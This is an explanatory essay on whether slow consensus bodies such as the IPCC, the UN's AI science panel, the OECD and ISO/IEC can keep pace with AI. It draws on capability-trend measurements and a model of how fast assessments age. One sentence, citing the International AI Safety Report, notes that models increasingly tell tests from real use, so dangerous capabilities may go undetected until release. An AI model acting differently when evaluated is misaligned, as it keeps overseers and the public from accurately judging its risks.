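# Can slow consensus bodies govern AI? How the UN, the IPCC, the OECD, ISO and IEC keep up with change

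## What consensus bodies do, and how fast AI is changing

A consensus body is an organisation that adopts a text only if no member sustains an objection or a near-unanimous vote approves it. Governments have long used such bodies for matters that cross borders, from the state of the climate to the design of a data format, and several of these bodies have worked on artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. They take months to many years to finish a report, a set of principles or a technical standard. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now change markedly within months. Whether slow bodies can govern AI depends largely on what "govern" means and how fast AI is actually changing.

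### The bodies

People who propose an international body for AI often take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. The IPCC has 195 member governments. Volunteer scientists write its reports, which summarize published climate research. The reports are not binding and avoid recommending policies.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards, which are documents that set out how to build, test or manage something. ISO's members are national standards institutes, IEC's members are national committees, and many of the drafters work in industry. The two organisations run a joint committee on information technology, which has a subcommittee for AI. Their standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them.

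The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy, and produces statistics, analysis and shared policy texts. Its 2019 AI Principles set out expectations for governments and developers, such as transparency and accountability. The principles are a recommendation, so they carry political weight but are not legally binding.

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations too, but it can also create new bodies. On 26 August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which states had promised a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact. The panel's 40 members are independent scientists and other experts from all five UN regions. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, will issue thematic briefs on fast-moving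 issues, and is due to present its next annual report at a UN meeting in May 2027.

The International AI Safety Report does the same kind of work, though it is a document rather than an organisation. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second, with contributions from more than 100 experts, in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Like the UN panel's report, it is a scientific assessment. Appointed experts sum up existing research for governments without recommending policy, and the report is not binding.

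### Three things "govern" can mean

Some of the disagreement about whether slow bodies can govern AI arises because "govern" can refer to three different activities. It can mean informing governments about what AI does and what could go wrong. It can mean setting shared norms or technical standards, which firms and states follow because others do or because a buyer requires it. It can also mean imposing binding rules, with penalties for breaking them.

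The IPCC, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report inform policymakers. The OECD, ISO and IEC set norms and standards, as the General Assembly does more loosely. Binding rules on AI developers come from legislatures, regulators and treaties, not from any of these bodies. Their work can still enter law indirectly, since a parliament can copy an OECD definition into a statute and a regulator can accept compliance with a technical standard as a sign of compliance with the law.

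One speed is unlikely to suit all this work, because some of it goes out of date much faster than the rest. The principle that someone should answer for an AI system's mistakes needs little revision after five years, while a statement about what the best models cannot yet do may be out of date before policymakers read it.

### What counts as consensus

"Consensus" also means different things in different bodies. In the IPCC, it means that governments go through a report's summary with its authors and agree on each sentence. In the General Assembly, it means that a resolution passes without a vote because no state asks for one, even if quite a few states dislike the text. The OECD needs the agreement of all its members, though a member may abstain and let the others go ahead.

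ISO and IEC use a weaker test. They define consensus as general agreement with no sustained opposition on substantive issues from any important part of the interests concerned. They state that it need not mean unanimity, so a lone objector is heard but can be overruled.

Among the experts who write assessments of AI, "consensus" means only broad agreement, and no outsider has a veto. Strictly speaking, the International AI Safety Report does not come from a consensus body. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel, but the panel "provided technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues. The writing team had full discretion over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

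That makes it a useful comparison. If an assessment that no government can veto still falls behind the frontier, some of the delay must come from gathering evidence, drafting and review rather than from diplomatic bargaining.

### How fast the frontier moves

Both AI assessments focus on the same difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. The faster capabilities grow, the worse the dilemma gets.

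The best-known measure of that rate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it in March 2025 as the "time horizon": the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. For most tasks the human duration is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The AI model, equipped with software tools, then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

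$p(t) = \dfrac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $p(t)$ the model's chance of completing it, $h$ the time horizon, and $\beta$ a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. If $\beta$ were 1, a task four times as long as the horizon would succeed one time in five.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long an AI agent works alone. An agent is typically several times faster than a human on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used for comparison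 are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models could by then finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The long-run trend is much slower: in January 2026 METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days, about seven months, over the whole series of models since GPT-2 in 2019, which is growth of a little over three and a half times a year.

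The one-hour and work-week figures come from different sets of tasks, however. METR's older set no longer had enough hard tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. The November figure rests on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR had to estimate how long humans would take on most of them, as Faisal noted. If a work week is 40 hours, going from one hour to 40 in twenty months means doubling about every 3.8 months. That is reassuringly close to METR's own rate, but the check is rough because the two figures come from different tests.

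Statisticians and hobbyists have examined the method, and the trend has held up better than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger humans, a bias that might change the doubling time and that the reanalysis could not test for.

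Fithian (2026) raised a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them thirty are nearly equally hard for AI, while beyond thirty minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the early part of the trend somewhat less impressive, but has little effect on the recent part, which starts at about an hour, above the range where difficulty barely changes.

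### A benchmark that lasted eight months

AI is improving just as fast on a very different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The test puts an AI agent into a small turn-based game with no instructions or stated goal. The agent has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan. Humans can solve all of the games. The score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many a human takes when playing the game for the first time.

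At the launch the best frontier model scored 0.51%. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Then the scores jumped. On 3 September the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with two results for one model: 62.7% on the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next. By mid-November the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score also needed the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gave the standard results beside the adapted ones:

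| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026 results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the standard setup Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads, at 81.2%. The foundation is already building a replacement test for early 2027.

The gap between the columns should worry anyone who writes assessments for governments. In the same month, a summary could defensibly have said that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70% or that it scored 100%, and either figure would mislead without a description of the setup. The software around a model can also improve while the model stays the same. In the summer, Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public set of games with models already on the market, by having them write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened.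 Counting new model releases would miss a gain like that.

By late 2026, a year was too coarse a unit for measuring AI progress, though people still commonly describe it in yearly jumps and an annual report almost has to. Bengio and colleagues, for example, wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Reliable success is a stricter standard than the even odds METR uses, so the half-hour figure is not comparable with the work-week figure. Later that year, ARC-AGI-3 went from under 8% to nearly solved in about two months, and neither international assessment published an edition in that time.

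### Capability, use and risk

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models against the check. Progress may well be slower where correctness is harder to verify, as it is in much of the work that governments care about. Tenfold yearly change therefore may not extend to everything AI touches.

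Tests on real work suggest the same. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of the company's own researchers, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The investor Ramez Naam, whose figures Faisal relays, used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate the longest real tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, and got about 9 and 16 minutes. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as high.

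The pace of AI adoption varies by region. Bengio and colleagues found that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, but that probably fewer than one person in ten did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Benchmark results are an even weaker guide to risk, which also depends on who has access to a model, what safeguards surround it and how well others can defend themselves. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. How much the danger increased depended on how well those safeguards worked. Tests can also understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had more often begun to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. A body that updated its benchmark figures every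 week would still have to work out what they meant for the public, using evidence from outside the laboratory that arrives more slowly.

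## How an update schedule turns into out-of-date evidence

Evidence about the harm a technology does tends to arrive late, and people have disagreed about why since long before anyone worried about frontier models. The cause matters because a faster report can remove only some kinds of delay.

### Why oversight comes late

Discussions of this problem usually start with a dilemma that Collingridge (1980) described in *The social control of technology*, drawing on cases such as nuclear power and the car. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time they know, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily. In 1908 it would have been simple to redesign the car, but nobody could foresee that cars would cause smog. When the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to exhaust fumes in the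 1950s, cars were already widespread. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct or reverse once they learn more, rather than relying on better prediction.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds its strongest form too pessimistic. Regulators often did well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, since a new engine does not change the chemistry of its exhaust. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where nobody could calculate the risks properly but a small number of competent operators built in many layers of precaution. Regulators had more difficulty when the mechanism of harm was new, when the harm depended mostly on how people chose to use the technology, or when the technology was too loosely defined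 to regulate as one thing, a group in which the article includes AI.

Legal scholars have a related worry about the speed of institutions, which they call the "pacing problem". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the arguments for it. In his chapter, Marchant argues that lawmakers write rules for a static world, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed in recent decades while science has sped up. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied clean-up requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for changes to it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standard periodically.

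The writer Larry Downes put the problem more starkly: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) objects that this framing treats technology as an outside force acting on society. The objection has some merit for AI, where a few companies choose when to release each model and have begun to hold some back, but legislatures are still slow.

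Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that lawmakers should mostly not try to keep up. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and courts can extend old principles of liability and contract case by case. Legislators who write a statute for one technology have to guess the answers before the questions have settled, and the statute is then hard to amend. This is a good argument for general rules, but it is weaker where lawsuits work badly. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI can be hard to trace to any one design choice, with responsibility spread over developers, application builders and users.

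Marchant first proposed faster rule-making, expiry dates for laws and compulsory periodic reviews. He later put more weight on "soft law", meaning norms without legal force. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he defends it as the least bad option for AI. The OECD's principles and ISO's voluntary standards are soft law, so part of the proposed remedy for slow legislatures comes from consensus bodies that also have a pacing problem.

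The evidence dilemma is about the speed of research. Bengio and colleagues say evidence is scarce because scientists cannot yet reliably predict or explain what models do, and because developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves. They warn against both acting too soon and waiting too long. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) stresses the danger of waiting, which brings it closer to Collingridge. The panel still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", because harder tests, methods for looking inside models and monitoring after release could produce evidence sooner. This optimism is about methods people could develop, since the report describes today's methods for evaluating AI as underdeveloped.

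A publishing schedule controls the time between evidence appearing and a government reading it in an assessment. Publishing more often would not make a two-year study of harm finish sooner, and it would do little about a parliament that takes three years to pass a bill and nothing about a technology that everyone already depends on. Simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of how much the publishing delay matters.

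### A model of age at use

Suppose a body stops taking in new research on a certain date, needs $L$ months to finish and publish, and brings out a new edition every $T$ months. $L$ is the production lag and $T$ the update interval. On publication day the newest evidence in the report is already $L$ months old. It goes on ageing until the next edition replaces it, when it is $L + T$ months old. A government that opens the latest edition on a random day will therefore find evidence of this age:

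$A_{\text{average}} = L + \dfrac{T}{2}, \qquad A_{\text{maximum}} = L + T$

Engineers use the same arithmetic for networks of sensors. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys that work. The age of the latest reading rises steadily, drops when a new reading arrives, and then rises again.

If a capability doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{A/d}$ by the time the evidence is $A$ months old. The table below illustrates this with a three-month lag and METR's two doubling times, seven months for the long-run trend and 3.6 months for the recent one. The yearly schedule resembles that of the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, thirteen months after the first, and drew on evidence published before December 2025.

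| Update interval | Average age | Growth by then, $d$ = 7 | Growth by then, $d$ = 3.6 | Maximum age | Growth by then, $d$ = 7 | Growth by then, $d$ = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 2.4× | 5.7× | 15 months | 4.4× | 18× |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.8× | 3.2× | 9 months | 2.4× | 5.7× |
| Near zero | 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× |

At the slower rate, a yearly report seems tolerable, because a reader who knows that the best models can now do tasks two or three times as long as the report describes can probably still use it. At the faster rate, the same report understates the length of those tasks by a factor of nearly six on an ordinary day, and by a factor of 18 just before its replacement appears.

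Publishing twice a year helps a good deal, but a shorter interval between editions cannot remove the production lag. If each finding still took three months to pass through drafting and review, even a body that published continuously would be out by a factor of 1.8 at the faster rate. Cutting one month from the lag reduces the average age of the evidence as much as cutting two months from the interval.

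Shortening the interval can also lengthen the lag. Yates and colleagues explain that a source that sends updates as fast as it can may leave the receiver with older information, because updates queue up in the network. Work can also queue up for authors and reviewers. If a body halved its interval from twelve months to six, and the extra work for the same people increased the lag from three months to six, the average age would still be nine months, although the maximum age would fall from 15 months to 12.

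Irregular editions make things worse. For a fixed lag, the survey's general formula reduces to

$A_{\text{average}} = L + \dfrac{E[T^2]}{2\,E[T]}$

where $E$ stands for the average over many editions. A body that alternates between gaps of 6 and 18 months still publishes once a year on average, but its average age is 10.5 months and not nine, because a reader is more likely to turn up during a long gap than a short one.

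If anything, the table understates how out of date the evidence is. It gives the growth at the average age, but growth is exponential, so the months when the evidence is oldest raise the average more than the months when it is newest lower it. Averaged over the year, the growth factor at the faster rate is 7.0, not 5.7. The table also measures age from the evidence cut-off, when the newest studies had already appeared, but the experiments in those studies took place earlier. If a typical study comes out three months after its tests of the models, the tests are twelve months old on average and the growth factor at the faster rate is ten.

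Governments add their own delay after publication. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Even if a ministry took only one year to turn a yearly report into a rule, the evidence would be 21 months old on average when the rule took effect. Over those months, the capability would have grown eightfold at the slower rate or 57-fold at the faster one.

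### Seven years between editions

The IPCC publishes full assessments roughly every seven years. With an 84-month interval and the same three-month lag, which is generous for a report this large, the evidence is 45 months old on average and 87 months old at most. With a seven-month doubling time, the growth factor is about 86 at the average age and 5,500 at the maximum. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the factors are about 5,800 and 19 million.

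The last of those numbers is not a prediction, because multiplying today's horizon of about a 40-hour work week by 19 million gives a task that would occupy one person for some 377,000 working years. No human completion time exists for tasks longer than a forty-year career, which is about 80,000 hours, or 2,000 work weeks. The horizon would pass that length in about three years and four months at the faster rate, and in nearly six and a half years at the slower rate.

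The measurements reach their limit much sooner. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used to measure the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR added longer tasks in January 2026, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

The model is more reliable for the past than for the future. On the long-run trend, an assessment with a cut-off in early 2019 would have missed more than a thousandfold growth by early 2025. Even if future growth departs from that trend, a body on a seven-year cycle should not expect its capability figures to stay current until the next edition.

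### What ages and what lasts

However, an assessment contains much besides capability figures, and some of those figures cannot keep growing exponentially because they are percentages, which stop at 100. The UN panel reported that the best models' score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. A score that close to the maximum will stay roughly right for years, but readers won't be able to use it to tell a very capable model from a better one.

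Yates and colleagues allow for differences of this kind by separating the age of information from the penalty for using it at that age. As data get older, the error from using them levels off if the observed system is stable and grows exponentially if it is unstable. The penalty can also jump at a certain age. A time horizon behaves like the unstable case. Much of what Bengio and colleagues wrote about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hardly ages at all. Whether such a model is strong or weak, nobody can recall its weights after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. Their division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses should also last for some time. In the regulatory record in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, knowledge of how a harm comes about likewise stayed useful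 while the products changed.

Such knowledge can also become wrong suddenly. Some current rules assign safety duties according to the computing power used to train a model. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which weakens the link between training and capability behind those rules. Raising the rules' computing threshold would not fix this. In an earlier case, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons widely and thought them benign until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed in the 1970s that they could destroy ozone. A report on their safety could have been sound for decades and then badly wrong within a year, and the formula for average age could not have predicted the change.

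Forecasts can partly make up for a report's age. If a report gives a growth rate along with its figures, readers can bring the figures up to date, and even a fairly inaccurate rate can be useful. Suppose the report gives a doubling time of seven months and the true one is 3.6. After nine months, an estimate extrapolated at the report's rate is too low by a factor of 2.3, while the original figure is too low by a factor of 5.7. After fifteen months, the factors are about 4 and 18. In this example, a poor forecast reduces the error more than moving to twice-yearly editions would.

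Forecasts of AI progress have been uneven. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR's first report in 2025 already mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months, but the report had only six data points. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues still found the fast rate, though the slowdown could come in 2027.

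Extrapolation can also overestimate progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of real research tasks that models could do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart implied. If so, a reader who extrapolated from an old benchmark figure would have had a better estimate of current benchmark results but a worse estimate of the research tasks models could do.

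The 2026 International AI Safety Report addresses this uncertainty partly by using four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress. Because that range is so wide, it will probably not go out of date, but it also does little to correct an old number.

Many government decisions depend on whether models can do a particular dangerous thing, so a sixfold gain matters only if it carries them across that threshold. If the threshold is $k$ times the best capability at the evidence cut-off, models reach it after $d \log_2 k$ months. If it is four times that capability, models improving at the slower rate reach it 14 months after the cut-off, and a yearly report's finding that they have not reached it is wrong for only the last month before the report is replaced. At the faster rate, they reach it after about seven months, and the finding is wrong for nearly eight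 of the report's twelve months.

The maximum factors in the table can be read as safety margins. At the slower rate, the claim "models cannot yet do this" will hold until the next yearly edition if the task was more than 4.4 times beyond the frontier at the cut-off. At the faster rate, the task must have been more than 18 times beyond it. If authors stated how far beyond the frontier they thought a danger was, readers could judge how long their claim about what models cannot do would hold.

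The bodies would first have to measure how far AI is from a threshold, which is hard. ErnestScribbler found that counting the attempts at which humans failed raises METR's time horizons by 28–47%, equal to between one and two months of progress at the faster rate. The possible 2.3-fold error from the human timings equals a little over four months. Moving from yearly to twice-yearly editions reduces the average age of the evidence by three months. A body that published the extra editions without improving the measurements could therefore still misdate the crossing of a threshold by more than the three months it had gained.

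## How long the IPCC takes to report

The IPCC's first assessment took 21 months, from November 1988 to August 1990, and its sixth took 89 months, from October 2015 to March 2023. A new assessment body for AI would not have to start out slow, but the pressures that slowed the IPCC could slow it too.

### From outline to approval

Each assessment has three volumes, written by separate working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines their findings.

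Under the IPCC's (2018) procedures, a report starts with a scoping meeting, where nominated experts draft an outline. If governments decide to go ahead, they agree on the outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the working group's elected bureau chooses from the nominees, aiming for a range of views, regions and experience and a balance of men and women.

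Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight more weeks. Governments comment once again on the summary for policymakers, and their delegates then meet the authors to approve it line by line. The delegates "accept" the underlying chapters as a balanced account without debating their wording.

The IPCC gives dates for most of these stages in the sixth cycle's Working Group I volume. Carbon Brief's April 2026 *Q&A* on the current standoff between governments gives the start of the cycle and the date of the synthesis.

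| Stage (Working Group I, sixth cycle) | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Start of cycle to scoping meeting | October 2015 – May 2017 | 19 months |
| Scoping to approved outline | May – September 2017 | 4 months |
| Author selection and first draft | September 2017 – April 2019 | 19 months |
| Expert review | 29 April – 23 June 2019 | 8 weeks |
| Revision | June 2019 – March 2020 | 8 months |
| Government and expert review | 2 March – 5 June 2020 | 14 weeks |
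| Revision and final draft | June 2020 – May 2021 | 11 months |
| Government review of the summary | 4 May – 20 June 2021 | 7 weeks |
| Line-by-line approval | 26 July – 6 August 2021 | 2 weeks |
| Other volumes and synthesis | August 2021 – March 2023 | 19 months |

The IPCC approved the volume 70 months after the cycle began, and outside reviewers first saw a draft 42 months in. The three formal reviews took about 29 weeks in total, including an extension of nearly six weeks for the pandemic. During the early years of the cycle, the IPCC also produced three special reports and revised its guidance on national emissions inventories, all by September 2019.

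According to the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021), Working Group I accepted literature up to 31 January 2021 for a report due out on 9 August, about six months later. The final round of government review and approval took up about half of that time. In the IPCC's (2021) timetable for Working Group II, it took up about four-fifths of the equivalent period.

The same timetable had an earlier deadline that matters more for fast-moving research. Papers had to be submitted to a journal by 1 November 2020, ten months before the cut-off for accepted papers. When governments were due to approve the summary in February 2022, even the newest study had been submitted more than 15 months earlier. At METR's faster rate, an AI capability would have grown about 20-fold in that time, not counting any interval between editions. The synthesis came out nearly 26 months after Working Group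 I's cut-off.

### How 21 months became 89

Carbon Brief's table of cycles makes it possible to see where the extra time went. The figures below count the months between its dates.

| Cycle | Start to agreed timeline | Timeline to first volume | First volume to synthesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (from 1988) | 7 | 12 | 2 | 21 |
| Second (from 1992) | 16 | 28 | 2 | 46 |
| Third (from 1997) | 13 | 27 | 8 | 48 |
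| Fourth (from 2002) | 19 | 39 | 9 | 67 |
| Fifth (from 2008) | 18 | 47 | 14 | 79 |
| Sixth (from 2015) | 23 | 47 | 19 | 89 |

Every IPCC assessment cycle took longer than the one before, and the sixth took 68 months longer than the first. About half of that increase came from drafting and review, another quarter from agreeing a timeline, and the rest from the growing gap between the first volume and the synthesis report. IPCC documents attribute the length of the sixth cycle to the pandemic and an unprecedented number of reports. Those factors can explain only the increase from the fifth cycle to the sixth, since the fifth was affected by neither and still took 79 months.

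Some of the growth comes from the amount of science. Working Group I drew on more than 14,000 publications in the sixth cycle, according to the IPCC. That is only about 60 for each of its 234 authors, though they presumably read many more than they used. The number of authors grew less than the number of countries they came from. Hicks and Ward, in *IPCC report writing process*, count 209 lead authors for the same volume in the fifth cycle. Together with 50 review editors, they came from 39 countries. The sixth cycle's 234 authors came from 66 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Volunteers spread over more countries probably take longer to coordinate.

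The IPCC's rules also grew. It adopted its present procedures in 1999 and had amended them seven times by 2013. Several of the amendments followed a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies. The IPCC now has a procedure for correcting errors, and each chapter normally has two to four review editors. These protections are sensible, and some of them take time.

Governments also have more at stake than they did in 1990. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the final sessions, describes how they try to shape a report from the election of the bureau through the outline, the nomination of authors and the reviews. It treats the line-by-line session as their last chance to do so, and notes that they often get the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. Since 2015 the Paris Agreement has also given the reports a formal use in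 a review of progress every five years. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said that governments' negotiations over the outlines for the seventh assessment "had some of the quality of an approval session".

The IPCC reports faster on narrower questions, but it still seems to need about three years. In December 2015 the countries that adopted the Paris Agreement asked it for a special report on warming of 1.5°C. The panel approved the report in October 2018, 34 months later, which is half the time that the sixth cycle's first full volume took. The IPCC outlined its current special report, on cities, in 2024 and plans to publish it in March 2027.

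### The dispute over the seventh cycle

The seventh cycle began in July 2023. In Istanbul the following January, governments agreed to publish the synthesis in 2029 but could not agree when to publish the three volumes. They failed again in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they failed for the sixth time in a row in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Every earlier cycle had a timeline within two years of starting.

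The dispute is about the global stocktake, the five-yearly review under the Paris Agreement. The first ended in 2023 and drew heavily on the sixth assessment. The second has a technical phase from June 2027 to June 2028 and ends with political decisions at the UN climate summit in November 2028. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three volumes out by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted a schedule built around the summit.

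The panel discussed the mismatch as early as 2017, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). It considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and adding special reports for each stocktake. The group it set up to choose among these options deadlocked.

In Addis Ababa delegates got as far as reducing seven proposals to four, with these approval dates:

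| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Volumes ready for the November 2028 summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

The quickest and slowest of these four schedules finish only ten months apart, after nearly three years of argument. Under all four, only the physical-science volume would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends.

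Skea suspended the session on 16 October with no timeline and no budget for 2027. The budget had become part of the dispute because the proposed schedules call for different meetings and reviews starting in 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session quotes Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, as saying that without a budget, the secretariat could not have spent the money it already had.

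That session took place online and ended early on 4 December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes the IPCC's press release, which announced an agreement that would let the panel "continue its work on all planned products". Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, called the release "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. The budget is partial, and Skea called it a "severe compromise". Governments will discuss the timeline again in Singapore in March 2027.

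Drafting continued throughout the deadlock. About 650 people attended the first joint meeting of lead authors in Paris in December 2025, and all three working groups had submitted preliminary drafts by the following March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), an account of the Bangkok session. Skea said in April that the science "has not been held up". Governments had been approving the work one year at a time, an arrangement Skea had earlier called the "worst option", and Vautard said the uncertainty was stressful for authors and for scientists who wanted their research included. Until the end of 2026, the deadlock reduced predictability and goodwill more than it delayed the writing. This will change in 2027 if governments still cannot choose.

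### Obstruction or inclusion

Several participants think the delay is deliberate. France deplored "attempts to arbitrarily slow down and postpone the publication schedule". In Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025), Lisa Schipper, an author of the sixth assessment, called the refusal to set a deadline "a clear tactic" for playing down climate science. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia said the countries opposing the faster schedule resemble the group that has slowed negotiations on cutting emissions.

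There are good reasons to allow more time. A later cut-off would let more work from poorer countries into the assessment, because researchers there find it harder to publish in academic journals. Kenya's representative to the IPCC, Patricia Nying'uro, said the faster timeline leaves developing countries too little time "to conduct research, publish their findings and have meaningful input". In Lima, Kenya called a slower timeline a "great equaliser". Small ministries also have to review long volumes, and the sixth cycle's physical-science volume ran to 1,300 pages. The IPCC's own rules support them on one point, telling working-group leaders to avoid or at least minimise overlaps between government reviews of different reports, and between those reviews and UN climate meetings.

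Supporters of the faster schedule reply that some overlap is useful. Vautard said the first reviews of two volumes coincide so that experts can read both drafts together. Skea cited another rule, which says the IPCC should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible.

The two sides also disagree about whether the faster schedule is unusually short. The quickest option would take 62 months from the start of the cycle to the last of the three volumes, and the slowest would take 72. The fourth cycle took 61 months and the fifth took 72. Luxembourg's claim that the faster schedule is not rushed compared with the fifth cycle is therefore slightly overstated, but the IPCC has worked at that pace before.

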